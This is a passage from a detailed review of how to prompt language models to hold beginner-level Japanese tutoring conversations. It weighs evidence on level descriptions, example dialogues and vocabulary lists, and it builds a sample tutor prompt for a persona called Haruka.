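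Each student tried both prompts, so comparing each student's two conversations would remove the differences in ability between students and might give a narrower interval. Even then, six students is a very small sample. A two-sided sign test, which uses only which prompt worked better for each student, would give a p-value of 0.03 if all six did better with the detailed prompt, and 0.22 if five did.

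Differences between topics add more noise to the comparison. Before each conversation, the student chose a new topic from three that the software had picked at random, so no student discussed the same topic under both prompts. An easy topic could make either prompt look good, and six conversations per prompt are too few for this to average out. Speech-recognition errors also affected some replies, which could make them confusing for reasons unrelated to the level of the language.

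### Whether prompting alone fails

Jin and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the published version that "prompting alone fails". Whether the results support this depends on what counts as failure.

The conclusion that prompting fails is fair for the two prompts tested, if the standard is a tutor that a beginner can follow. Even with the detailed prompt, students could not understand about two replies in five, which makes it hard to hold a conversation. When a separate program steered the same model's choice of words, only 16.7% of rounds were not understood. But the evidence does not show that adding detail to the prompt has no effect. Every measure of vocabulary and level moved in the right direction, in the simulations with both models and again with the students. The students' results alone are too uncertain to show whether the added detail helped.

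The conclusion is also broader than the experiment. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4 Turbo are both several generations old, and two prompts are a small sample. Xu and colleagues had a better result with prompting in English. In textbook-style dialogues, a prompt with a few examples controlled difficulty about as well as fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including one based on Llama 3.1 8B, but the prompted dialogues were of lower quality. More recent prompt-only methods go beyond a fixed system prompt. *Retcon*, for instance, gives the model instructions about difficulty in parentheses during the conversation.

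A longer prompt may not work better than a short one. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, included a pilot with minimal and expanded prompts. Learners' scores rose by an average of 14.27 percentage points when both the lesson-plan prompt and the tutor prompt were minimal, 12.06 when only the tutor prompt was expanded, and 8.85 when both were expanded. The differences were not significant for any of the three AI tutors tested. The pilot also measured learning, and a tutor can keep to a learner's level without teaching much. This weak result gives some reason to test a longer prompt before adopting it.

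### What the detailed prompt changed at once

Even if the improvement is real, the experiment cannot show which parts of the detailed prompt caused it. That prompt added a description of the level, an example dialogue, a list of known expressions and three extra rules all at once. Any one of these could account for most of the gain, and another could have made the results worse. A developer would want to know which of them matter, because the description takes a few lines to write but a suitable list of expressions takes much more work to compile.

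Repetition could also explain some of the difference, since a model might follow the limit more closely when the prompt keeps returning to it. The short prompt refers to the user's level in two places and the detailed prompt in eight. The detailed prompt also puts its rules in a numbered list under an instruction to always follow them, while the short prompt uses ordinary sentences. A third prompt that repeated the word "beginner" eight times without explaining it could have separated the effect of repetition from that of the added information.

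The rule about matching the user is harder to interpret because it can conflict with the target level. In 20 of the 25 simulated pairs, the student's level differed from the tutor's target. A tutor aiming at N5 with an N1 student was told both to stay simple and to match the user's abilities. If it followed the second instruction, its TMR would rise. When the target was above the student's level, matching would make the replies easier and lower the TMR but increase the ControlError. Matching could cause problems even when the levels agreed, because the simulated students did not always keep to their own level. In one published dialogue, the N5 student calls a temple gate 印象的 (impressive), although the scoring lists place the noun 印象 (impression) at N3. With the real students, the rule and the target mostly agreed, which may be another reason the detailed prompt helped more there.

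It is also uncertain how much this rule adds, because language models imitate the other speaker to some extent without any instruction. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) had 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 continue existing English conversations from three collections, with no instruction about style. In 39 of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the replies were significantly closer in length to the previous speaker's turn than randomly chosen turns were. In 30 of the 48, they were closer than the replies people had originally given. Models trained to follow instructions imitated less than models without that training. The study did not cover Japanese or learners' levels, but it suggests that a student who writes short, simple sentences will get shorter, simpler replies from the tutor even under the short prompt.

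For Haruka, the two instructions are easy to reconcile. The prompt could ask the model to match the student's way of speaking but never go above N5, even if the student uses a difficult word.

The vocabulary in the prompt creates a different problem. The researchers took the known expressions from the graded web text that they also used to train their other methods, but they scored the replies with the flashcard lists. Erjavec (2013), in *Japanese web corpus with difficulty levels jpWaC-L*, explains that the difficulty ratings in this corpus come from test specifications published in 2004. The JLPT then had four levels, none corresponding to N3, while the flashcard lists follow the present five. The two sources must therefore disagree about some words, so the model could lose points for using a word that its prompt had presented as known.

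Keeping the lists separate was still the right decision, but the simulated TMR may understate how well the model followed its instructions as a result. The results from students don't have this problem, because those scores depended on which words the students knew.

A better experiment would test every combination of the description, the dialogue and the list. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight prompts, and self-chat makes it easy to run them all. The combinations matter because the effect of several parts together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) shows how large this difference can be, though its models had to imitate mathematics pupils who had kept some skills and forgotten others. The error measure was the typical gap between the requested profile and the answers, on a scale where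 a simulated pupil who got half the questions right on every skill would score 0.5. Prompts with only instructions or only examples scored between 0.46 and 0.59, so they were about as far from the profile as that pupil. With both together, the error fell to 0.08 for fourth-grade skills and 0.12 for fifth-grade skills. Testing instructions and examples only separately would have suggested that neither was worth including.

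## Stating the persona and describing the level

The short and detailed prompts for Japanese differed in too many ways for their comparison to show the effect of describing the level by itself. Other studies come closer to isolating that effect, though mostly in English and on tasks other than conversation.

### Four ways to state the level

The shortest way to describe the level is with a label alone, such as "A1" or "N5". This relies on what the model learned about the label in training, which may be enough for a strong model. Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024) note in *From Tarzan to Tolkien* that GPT-4 can accurately describe every CEFR level when asked.

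A plain word such as "beginner" requires no knowledge of a scale, but it covers a wide range of students. Adding a scale label such as "A1" narrows that range. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan's Spanish tutor prompt uses both.

A prompt can also give an official description of what a learner at that level can do. The same Spanish prompt includes the three A1 statements from the CEFR's global scale, one of which is about exchanging personal details.

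Finally, a prompt can set concrete limits on the text. Roșcan and Nisioi (2025), in *Archaeology at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, did this for a competition in simplifying English texts. Their A2 prompt allows only the 1,500 most common words and sentences of 8 to 12 words with one idea each. It also limits verb forms to the simple present and past, "will", and a few modal verbs, and allows only seven connectors, such as "because" and "when". Their B1 prompt allows sentences of 15 to 22 words and adds the present perfect. A program can check some of these limits, such as sentence length, without estimating the text's CEFR level.

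### Why a can-do description is not a writing instruction

A can-do statement describes a person, so the model has to work out what text would suit that person. If Haruka's prompt says that the student can answer questions about where they live, the statement establishes that the topic is suitable but doesn't specify the wording. どこに住んでいますか and お住まいはどちらですか both mean "Where do you live?", but the second is a formal version that a first-year student probably won't know.

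The official descriptions can't settle this because they apply to every language and so don't specify particular verb endings or words. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan point out that the global scale is a summary meant partly for non-specialists, and that the CEFR's self-assessment grid contains little or no grammar. Their own prompt is also ambiguous because it presents the three statements as skills the student should master *after* A1. A model that took this literally might write for a slightly stronger student.

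Marzona, Goikhman and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced can-do statements with lists of permitted grammar in *Exploring Paraphrasing Strategies for CEFR A1-Level Constraints in LLMs*. But experts disagree about what belongs on such lists. Their English A1 prompt permits the present perfect and simple passives, while Roșcan and Nisioi's prompt forbids both at A2, a level higher. Marzona and colleagues' A1 vocabulary lists also contain 921 words for English but only 468 for Italian. Concrete limits specify exactly what the prompt writer means by a level, but they can still be wrong for a particular student.

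### Evidence that more description helps

The clearest evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, whose study introduced ControlError. They gave three models the plots of 50 simple stories and asked for a short English story at a randomly chosen CEFR level. They then added information about the level to the prompt step by step. The last three columns give the average ControlError:

| Information about the level | Tokens | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
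|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | 3.66 | 3.23 | 3.89 |
| Label only | 132 | 0.57 | 2.76 | 1.68 |
| Description of the target level | 211 | 0.39 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| The same, with an example text | 458 | 0.39 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| Descriptions of all six levels | 609 | 0.34 | 1.67 | 1.31 |
| The same, with an example at the target level | 935 | 0.28 | 1.53 | 1.19 |
| The same, with examples at all six levels | 2,206 | 0.30 | 1.86 | 1.58 |

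For GPT-4, most of the reduction in error came from giving the target level's label. Adding a description of that level removed about a third of the remaining error, far more than chance would explain (the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.03). In terms of levels, the typical miss shrank from about 0.75 of a level to 0.62. Describing the other five levels as well made a difference too small to be sure of.

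The label helped Llama 2 7B much less. Its error with the label was 2.76, compared with an expected 2.92 for a model that always wrote halfway between B1 and B2. The description then reduced its error by twice as much as the label had, probably because a description helps most when the model has learned only roughly what the label means. If so, a description may help current models less, since they are far stronger than these three.

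The longest prompt did worse than the one before it for all three models, so adding detail can also do harm. These results came from single stories, with errors averaged over all six levels. The closest evidence from conversation comes from Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, whose tutor prompts differed between levels only in the label, the plain word and the can-do statements. On one Spanish readability formula, replies at C1 scored 12 to 17 points lower (harder) than replies at A1, depending on the model. This shows that the wording had an effect, but not which part of it caused the difference.

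The evidence for concrete limits is weaker than it first appears. Roșcan and Nisioi conclude that their specific prompts worked better than generic ones, but their published results include no generic prompt. Most of their scores also come from a procedure in which classifiers checked each text and the model had up to five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved a root mean squared error of 0.122 levels this way, but that result reflects the procedure more than the prompt.

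Llama 3.1 8B allows a fairer comparison, because Roșcan and Nisioi also ran it with a single attempt per text, and its error was 0.561. Oviedo, Comelles and colleagues (2025), in *TaskGen at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, tried eight prompts with the same model on the same test, from simple instructions to a prompt of about 3,800 tokens with official reading descriptions, graded vocabulary and example sentences. The longest prompt had the lowest error, at 0.575, and the others ranged from 0.587 to 0.671. Roșcan and Nisioi's page of concrete limits therefore did about as well as a far longer prompt, although the two teams used different sampling settings. The choice among the eight prompts made little difference, since the best and worst were only a tenth of a level apart.

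Both teams found that matching the target level can make a text worse in other ways. Oviedo and colleagues' longest prompt preserved the original text's meaning least well of the eight. Under Roșcan and Nisioi's limits, Kimi K2 came second only to Claude Sonnet 4 on level, but its texts were repetitive and fragmented: "They dream they can fly. They dream they fall." A conversation partner that wrote like this would be easy to understand but tiring to talk to. Roșcan and Nisioi's B1 prompt also tells the model to produce patterns that automatic classifiers recognise as B1, so a good score may partly reflect writing for the classifier.

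### Evidence that it does not

Marzona and colleagues summarise Benedetto and colleagues' broad 2025 assessment of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral, Gemma and Llama 3. The prompts either named the CEFR level or briefly described what a learner at that level can communicate. GPT-4o-mini did best, but every model was inconsistent, and Marzona and colleagues infer that neither kind of prompt may be enough. They also report a study by Uchida (2025) in which only 5% of ChatGPT-4o's texts matched their target level, according to automatic analysis. Its texts for beginners (A1 and A2) tended to be too simple.

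Alfter (2024) used language models to build graded vocabulary lists in five languages. According to Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, asking for a number from 0 to 4 worked better than mentioning the CEFR. But the prompts did not describe the levels, so this is evidence only against using a label without explaining it.

The most direct evidence against describing the level in the prompt comes from the word-grading test by Riera Machin and colleagues. They gave four models prompts with and without the official CEFR descriptions, and with 0, 30 or 60 labelled words as examples. Adding the descriptions lowered the models' agreement with one expert word list in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest drop was for Gemini 2.5 Flash without examples, from a kappa of 0.655 to 0.580. The researchers suggest that longer prompts may introduce ambiguity and push the ratings upwards.

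The type of task explains part of this disagreement. Malik and colleagues' models wrote stories and the competition entries rewrote texts, which are both generation tasks. Grading words is classification, as is most of Alfter's task. Benedetto and colleagues tested both kinds of task, having models classify texts and score essays but also simulate students, which is generation in the learner role. None of this work tested a model in the role of a tutor.

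Model strength alone does not explain the difference. Mistral 7B Instruct appears in both Malik and colleagues' study and Riera Machin and colleagues', possibly in different versions. A description lowered its error when it wrote stories (from 1.68 to 1.20) but lowered its agreement with experts when it graded words without examples (from 0.368 to 0.314).

But the difference between generation and classification can't be the whole explanation either, because adding the CEFR scale helped Aya Expanse 32B rate the reading level of whole texts in several languages, which is also classification. Whether the description fits the thing being judged may matter more. "Can introduce themselves" is useful for judging a conversation or a passage, but almost useless for deciding whether "sharply" is a B1 or a B2 word. If fit is what matters, the word-grading result is a poor reason to leave a description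 out of Haruka's prompt, though it is a better reason to doubt that a can-do description will help the model choose individual words.

### How much persona to write

Research on the wording of personas has mostly measured whether the model answers questions correctly, not how simply it writes. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, gave Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions and told it that it was an expert in the subject. They chose seven subjects in which a one-sentence persona had reduced accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with no persona, then tried two more detailed versions. The moderate version listed the main areas the expert knew, and the rich version added more areas and more about the expert's skills.

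The moderate persona did better than the one-sentence persona in all seven subjects, but never better than no persona. The rich persona did better than the moderate one in four subjects, the same in two, and worse in human aging, where accuracy fell from level with the no-persona prompt to 3 points below it. The researchers attribute this loss to redundant detail.

This is weak evidence for keeping personas short. Judging by the published accuracies, each subject had about 100 questions, so the loss amounts to three questions. The gains are also doubtful, because the researchers picked subjects in which the one-sentence persona had done badly, and scores would probably have risen somewhat even if the new wording had no effect. The richer personas were also longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of length and content.

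The language in which the persona is written may also matter. When Zhuang and colleagues wrote the one-sentence persona in Japanese instead of English, the four Qwen3 models stayed within one percentage point of their English scores, but Llama 3 8B lost 7 points on the larger of the two benchmarks. The questions were still in English, so this result is only a reason to test both languages when using a small model.

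Extra biography may also lead a conversation partner to topics that are hard to discuss at the target level. If the prompt says that Haruka studies marine biology and restores old furniture, she is likely to mention both, and neither is easy to discuss at N5.

The phrase "you are a native speaker" might also make the limit harder to keep. Most text by native speakers is far above N5, so the phrase could counteract the level description. But native speakers often simplify their speech for learners, and a prompt that mentions the learner may lead the model to imitate that. The phrase may also have no effect, since models write at a near-native level by default and GPT-4 still responded strongly to a label.

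The earlier comparison doesn't show whether the phrase "native speaker" affects TMR, because both Japanese prompts used it to describe the tutor. A developer could test this in self-chat by comparing TMR at N5 for three versions of the same prompt: one with "native speaker", one with "Japanese teacher" and one with neither. Without such a test, the safest choice is to omit "native speaker", since Haruka's name and home city already imply it.

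### Haruka's prompt, extended

This version adds a fuller persona line, a level description and concrete limits. It is a starting point for testing:

> You are Haruka, a cheerful university student from Osaka. You are chatting in Japanese with a friend who is finishing first-year Japanese.
>
> Your friend is a beginner, at JLPT N5. They can read hiragana, katakana and basic kanji, and can follow short, slow conversations about everyday life.
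>
> Keep your own Japanese at or below N5, even if your friend writes something harder:
>
> - Write two or three short sentences, with one idea in each.
> - Use polite です/ます forms and standard Japanese, not Osaka dialect.
> - Use the present and past tenses. Avoid passive, causative and conditional forms.
> - Choose everyday words from the 800 or so that beginners learn first.
> - React to what your friend said, and ask no more than one question.

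The persona gives Haruka only a name, a temperament and an ordinary life to talk about. "Finishing first-year Japanese" roughly corresponds to N5. A prompt for a student in the third week would need a different line here and tighter limits below it.

The next paragraph combines the label, the plain word and a short description, since each uses few tokens and Malik and colleagues' results support describing the target level. It describes only N5, because describing every level took about 400 more tokens with GPT-4 for little gain. It also covers reading and listening, the skills the student needs to follow Haruka's replies.

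"Keep your own Japanese at or below N5" turns the description of the friend into an instruction about Haruka's writing. It also makes N5 the upper limit, even when the student tries a difficult word.

The limit on sentences also discourages padding. An English limit of 8 to 12 words would not transfer well to Japanese, because different programs divide verb endings into words differently. The instruction about polite forms is there because of the persona. Friends usually talk in plain forms, which many courses teach later, and a character from Osaka might say あかん instead of だめ (no good). TMR could miss あかん if it isn't on any list.

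The grammar line rules out endings like the one in 行かせられたくなかった, which TMR also misses. The 800-word figure follows the unofficial estimate for N5. It should make the model less likely to use 海水浴, but without a list the model has to infer which words are included. The last line is meant to prevent replies that stay within N5 by saying little or by stringing together unconnected statements. The single question gives the student one clear thing to answer.

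## Giving example dialogues

Haruka's prompt now describes a good reply in some detail but doesn't include an example. A developer can add a short dialogue in which she answers as she should. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, as opposed to zero-shot prompting, which gives the model only instructions. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) credits the research on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with making the technique popular.

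Example dialogues work because the model predicts each token from all the text before it. If that text contains several replies of about ten words that end in an easy question, the model is more likely to write another reply of the same kind. The examples don't change the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), so they have no effect on a conversation whose prompt leaves them out.

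Some models respond to example dialogues much better than others. In *How to Align Large Language Models for Teaching English?*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2024) used few-shot prompts to try to make two models talk as if to a five-year-old. GPT-4 simplified its language, but Llama 2 70B kept writing long replies with difficult words. Newer models have superseded both.

### What a dialogue can show

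Reply length is the simplest thing to demonstrate. A prompt can also state it as a number. The English-practice system in *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims for 10 to 15 words with the youngest Chinese schoolchildren and 20 to 30 with secondary pupils. But a number doesn't show how to use the words. In that system, the model should respond to the pupil, expand on the idea and then ask a question. It is easier to show how to fit all of this into a dozen words than to describe it.

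An example also shows what kind of question to ask. Haruka's prompt allows one question per reply, and both どんな映画でしたか (what kind of film was it?) and 映画の魅力は何だと思いますか (what do you think is the appeal of films?) fit that rule. A beginner can answer the first in two words, but answering the second takes an abstract noun and probably an opinion.

A description helps least with awkward topics. Park and colleagues wanted their chatbot to acknowledge an off-topic remark and gently return to the lesson, and they illustrated this with a child who says "I like baseball" during a conversation about the weather. The chatbot agrees that baseball is fun, mentions that they were talking about the weather, and asks a question the child can answer with one word, "Do you like sunny days?" The example shows what "gently" means, which the description alone leaves unclear.

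Haruka's problem is slightly different because her student may choose any topic. If the student brings up global warming, she could refuse, change the subject or explain it in words the student doesn't know. She could also say that summers in Japan are hotter than before, which stays on topic and within N5.

### How much examples improved level control

The most detailed test comes from the Google study that introduced *Retcon*, a way of labelling the conversation itself. The researchers wrote 20 English conversations of 20 turns each, mixing difficulty levels from A1 to C2. They used ten as examples and tested on the other ten. They gave Gemini Pro 1.1 between 0 and 20 turns of a test conversation and asked it to write the next turn at a specified CEFR level. With ten conversations, 21 history lengths, six levels and two attempts at each combination, there were 2,520 queries per condition.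 A BERT classifier rated every reply.

In the ordinary few-shot prompt, each example conversation stopped at a random point, followed by an instruction to reply at exactly one level, such as C2, and a reply at that level. Each example therefore demonstrated only one reply, however long the conversation was. The researchers tried up to ten example conversations, then made 20, 50 and 100 examples by ending the same ten at different turns.

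| Prompt | Example conversations | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0 | 1.621 | 1.27 |
| Ordinary examples, best result | 8 | 0.659 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary examples, largest number | 100 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Retcon, no example conversations | 0 | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Retcon, best result | 4 | 0.544 | 0.74 |

The last column is the square root of the error. Eight ordinary examples cut the squared error by about 59%, even though the zero-shot prompt already described all six CEFR levels. The result with 100 examples was slightly worse than with 8, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.659 ± 0.020 for 8 and 0.70 ± 0.044 for 100). The 100 examples came from only ten conversations, so the study doesn't show how the model would do with 100 examples drawn from more conversations.

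This improvement is much larger than the one in the story-writing experiment, where adding one example text lowered GPT-4's error only slightly. The mixed levels in the Google conversations may explain part of the difference. A model writing an A1 reply right after a C2 turn has to avoid imitating the C2 text, and the examples show that the level can change abruptly. Haruka's target stays at N5 throughout, so examples may help her less than they helped Gemini.

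### How Retcon uses the current conversation

In serialized fiction, to "retcon" is to revise earlier events so that they fit a later story. The Google method does something similar to a chat history. It rewrites the record as if someone had asked for every earlier reply at the level the reply actually had:

1. A classifier measures the level of each earlier reply by the model.
2. The application inserts an instruction before that reply, asking for the measured level.
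3. It treats the example conversations, if there are any, in the same way.
4. At the end of the prompt, it asks for the next reply at the level the student really needs.
5. Once the model has replied, the classifier measures the new reply, which becomes another labelled example.

Suppose Haruka's conversation has reached its fourth turn. The table shows the prompt before and after labelling, with invented levels:

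| Text in the prompt | Instruction before it, ordinary prompt | Instruction before it, Retcon |
|---|---|---|
| Haruka: 昨日は何をしましたか。 (What did you do yesterday?) | – | Write at exactly N5 |
| Student: 海に行きました。 (I went to the sea.) | – | – |
| Haruka: 海水浴日和でしたね。 (It was perfect weather for sea bathing, wasn't it?) | – | Write at exactly N2 |
| Student: はい、とても楽しかったです。 (Yes, it was great fun.) | – | – |
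| Haruka's next reply, not yet written | Write at exactly N5 | Write at exactly N5 |

Haruka was also supposed to stay within N5 in her second turn, but her sentence was too difficult. Without level labels, it looks like an acceptable reply, and the model may continue in the same style. Labelling it N2 makes it an example of that level, and the contrast with her opening question shows the model what N5 means.

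*Towards Reducing Foreign Language Anxiety Using Level-Appropriate Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a chatbot that revises difficult replies before sending them and stores only the accepted versions, so the rejected ones never become examples for later turns.

Even with no example conversations, Retcon's error was about half that of the zero-shot prompt (0.821 against 1.621). That average includes queries with no history, where there was nothing to label, so the benefit must come from later turns. Retcon also did better than ordinary few-shot prompting at every number of example conversations tested except one, where the confidence intervals overlapped. Retcon's prompts are longer because they contain more instructions, but it still did better when compared with few-shot prompts of similar length, apart from the same exception.

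Something besides the number of labelled replies must contribute to Retcon's lower error. Retcon with eight example conversations contained 80 to 100 labelled replies and had an error of 0.56, while 100 ordinary examples had an error of 0.70. The researchers suggest that the examples' density and closeness to the final instruction also matter, but they didn't test these factors separately. Part of the gain may come from reminding the model about levels throughout the conversation.

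### How far the Retcon results apply

The study tested one Gemini model, since superseded, on one task in English. A newer model may follow the zero-shot instructions better, leaving less room for improvement. The 2,520 queries per condition came from only ten test conversations, so the narrow confidence intervals don't show how well the method would work on other topics.

The conversation histories were fixed, so after Gemini wrote a reply, the next query used the researchers' text instead. In a live chat, Haruka's earlier replies would all be attempts at N5, so the labels might offer fewer contrasts, and a classifier error would remain in the history.

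The same classifier labelled the examples and scored the replies. If it wrongly rates clipped fragments as ideal A1 English, the model learns from the labelled examples to write fragments, which then score well. This could inflate the scores of both few-shot methods relative to the zero-shot prompt, which contained no labelled replies. Scoring the replies with a second classifier or a panel of teachers would be fairer.

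To use Retcon with Haruka, a developer would need a Japanese classifier that works on very short texts. A simpler option might be to label each reply with its number of words above N5, counted using a word list. Nobody has tested this version, and it would miss difficult grammar.

### Reaching the level with a poor reply

Replies published in the Google study show why level accuracy and dialogue quality need separate scores. In one conversation, two campers have forgotten their matches, and the student points out that fetching some would mean a two-hour hike each way, ending after dark. Asked for an A1 reply, Gemini with Retcon wrote "Dark?" The classifier gave this a perfect score, although it barely answers the student. At A2, Retcon produced "Not good.", while ordinary few-shot prompting produced "Maybe we can ask another group if they have some matches." Retcon's reply was closer to the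 target level (0.9 levels too easy, versus 1.4 levels too hard), but the few-shot reply moves the conversation forward.

Yuan and colleagues measured a similar loss when they trained Llama 3.1 8B. A reward based only on rules for vocabulary, length and form cut vocabulary violations from 55.26% to 2.57%. It also made the replies more repetitive, and their average quality score, as judged by GPT-5.1, fell from 4.23 to 3.84 out of 5. Adding rewards for quality and variety raised the score to 4.34, while violations rose to 6.79%, so a model can keep to a low proficiency level without making the conversation dull.

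As a baseline for textbook dialogues, Xu and colleagues gave Qwen-plus a few examples in its prompt. A reply counted as successful if it was natural and completed an assigned task, such as asking whether a friend can ride a bike. On average, 90.8% of the prompted replies succeeded, compared with 96.6% for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. Much of the gap came from C2, where only 79.0% of the prompted replies succeeded, compared with 93.2% at A1 and 95.9% at A2.

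The difficulty scores are more worrying for a beginner. On Xu and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the prompted A1 and A2 replies averaged practically the same, at 0.224 and 0.231. The fine-tuned models did no better at separating the two levels, possibly because Qwen-plus had generated their training data. The study does not report how many examples there were or how Qwen-plus did without them, so it is also unclear how much they contributed.

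Oviedo and colleagues tested eight prompts for Llama 3.1 8B in the TSAR 2025 text-simplification competition, four of which included two pairs of original and simplified texts. Adding the pairs to a prompt with simple instructions changed the level error from 0.663 to 0.671, and adding them to the longest prompt raised it from 0.575 to 0.636. Neither change means much, because two of the prompts with examples have identical published wording but scored 0.671 and 0.587. The effect on meaning was more consistent, as all four prompts with examples preserved the original meaning better (0.777 to 0.787) than any of the four without (0.754 to 0.772). The examples seem to have shown the model what to keep when simplifying, without helping it match the target level more accurately.

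Isolated sentences may help even less. Barayan, Camacho-Collados and Alva-Manchego (2024), in *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification*, had models rewrite difficult English sentences at A1, A2 or B1. The share of results within one level of the target was as follows:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Level only | 51.7% | 44.8% |
| Level and description | 52.0% | 46.3% |
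| Level and three example sentences | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| All of these | 52.5% | 48.2% |

The example sentences were at the right level, but they had no originals beside them, so they didn't show how to simplify anything. The percentages are probably too low. English teachers placed 80% of a sample of GPT-4 Turbo's sentences within one level of the target, while the classifier placed only 42.2% of the same sentences there. The differences between prompts are still small, but they suggest that an example should show the whole task, which for Haruka means the student's message as well as her reply.

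### Choosing the examples

No single number of examples is best for every model and task. Gemini did best with eight ordinary example conversations or four labelled ones, on a task that covered six levels. Haruka needs only one level, so fewer may be enough. Adding examples can also reduce accuracy on classification tasks. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, found that too many examples made some models worse at sorting software requirements. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* reports that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more. A developer could compare zero, one, four and eight dialogues in self-chat.

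The Google researchers report that examples of a fixed length worked well only when they matched the length of the live conversation, so they varied the length. They give no figures for this. If it holds for other models, a single short example, such as the six-turn dialogue in Jin and colleagues' detailed prompt, may help less as the conversation grows. Using examples of different lengths is an easy way to guard against this.

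The evidence for matching the example to the target level is a little stronger. In the story-writing experiment, a single example at the target level worked at least as well as examples at all six levels. Common sense also suggests that a difficult word in an "N5" example would make the model more likely to use such words. The developer should check every reply in the example against a word list and ask a teacher to read it.

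The advice to vary the topics is based only on reasoning, since none of these studies compared examples on one topic with examples on several. A model given only a dialogue about films might keep returning to films. Using several topics would also make it clearer that the examples demonstrate a way of speaking.

### Haruka's prompt with an example

This passage can follow the list of limits in Haruka's prompt:

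> The dialogue below shows how you write. It is not part of the real conversation, so do not refer to it or reuse its topics.
>
> Your friend writes 「昨日、映画を見ました。」 and you answer 「いいですね。私も映画が好きです。どんな映画でしたか。」 Your friend writes 「地球温暖化の映画でした。」 and you answer 「むずかしい映画ですね。日本の夏も前より暑いです。」 Your friend writes 「ハルカさんは夏が好きですか。」 and you answer 「はい、好きです。よく海に行きます。夏と冬とどちらが好きですか。」

Translated into English, the dialogue begins with the friend saying they saw a film yesterday. Haruka says she likes films too and asks what kind it was. The friend answers that it was about global warming, and Haruka says the film sounds difficult and that summers in Japan are also hotter than before. When the friend asks whether she likes summer, she says she often goes to the sea and asks whether the friend prefers summer or winter.

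Each of Haruka's replies has two or three short sentences and reacts to what the friend has just said. In the second, she makes a simple observation about 地球温暖化 (global warming) without repeating the word, which the friend may have looked up. She doesn't ask a question there, because if all three replies ended with one, the model might turn every conversation into an interview. In the third, she says 海に行きます (go to the sea) instead of the harder 海水浴 (sea bathing).

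The opening instruction is meant to stop the model from treating the example as something that really happened. Without it, Haruka might greet a new student by asking about yesterday's film. The Google prompts also separate examples from the live chat by marking where each conversation starts. If Haruka still brings up films or summer too often in testing, the first thing to try is adding a second dialogue on another topic.

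## Listing the words and expressions the user knows

Haruka's prompt calls for everyday words from the 800 or so that beginners learn first, but the model has to infer which words those are. A known-expressions list gives the model some or all of them. Jin and colleagues' detailed prompt included one, but we can't tell from their results how much it helped. Other studies come closer to measuring the effect of such a list, though most tested written texts rather than live conversation.

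### Three instructions that look alike

A prompt can attach the same list to three different instructions:

- *Use only these words.* The list is the entire permitted vocabulary, and any other word is a violation, however easy it is.
- *Prefer these words.* An unlisted word is a violation only if a listed word would have done the job.
- *Treat these words as a sample of the level.* An unlisted word is a violation only if it is harder than the level the list illustrates. Jin and colleagues' prompt was of this kind.

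Suppose Haruka's prompt lists 12 words: 私 (I), 友達 (friend), 海 (sea), 映画 (film), 学校 (school), 昨日 (yesterday), 行く (go), 見る (see), する (do), 好き (like), 大きい (big) and とても (very). The student mentions a trip to the sea, and Haruka replies:

> いいですね。私も海が大好きです。昨日、友達と鎌倉で海水浴をしました。波がとても大きかったです。
> (That's nice. I love the sea too. Yesterday I went sea bathing in Kamakura with a friend. The waves were very big.)

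Leaving aside particles and polite endings, the reply has 12 words, and seven of them are on the list in some form. The table shows how each instruction treats the other five, assuming that 大好き is at N5 and 波 is above it:

| Word | Use only | Prefer | Sample of N5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| いい (nice) | Violation | Allowed, no listed word fits | Allowed |
| 大好き (love) | Violation | Violation, とても好き would do | Allowed |
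| 鎌倉 (Kamakura) | Exempt as a name | Exempt as a name | Exempt as a name |
| 海水浴 (sea bathing) | Violation | Violation, 海に行きました would do | Violation |
| 波 (waves) | Violation | Allowed, no listed word fits | Violation |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last two instructions give the same total but for different words, and they need different checks. A program can use a larger graded list to find words above N5, but a person or another model has to judge whether a listed word would have fitted.

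The prompt should say whether names are exempt and whether the reply must use the exact forms on the list, because both affect the count even under "use only", the strictest rule. If names are not exempt, the total rises from four violations to five. If the reply must also use the exact forms, しました and 大きかった become violations and the total is seven.

### A list of permitted Chinese characters

Lin-Zucker, Bellassen and Zucker (2025), in *Prompting ChatGPT for Chinese Learning as L2*, tested a "use only" instruction for Chinese characters. Their system prompts told GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to act as a Chinese tutor and use only words written entirely with characters on the list for the student's level. The prompts also told the model to check its answer against the list and rephrase it if necessary. Each prompt had one version that included the list and another that kept the instruction but left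 the list out.

A program requested ten kinds of reading and writing activity at three levels, ten times each, which makes 600 replies per model. These are the average shares of off-list characters, calculated from the published results for each activity (A1+ is a step between A1 and A2):

| Level | GPT-4o, no list | GPT-4o, list | GPT-4o-mini, no list | GPT-4o-mini, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 16.1% | 7.1% | 22.7% | 21.9% |
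| A1+ | 12.8% | 8.3% | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| A2 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.9% | 7.1% |

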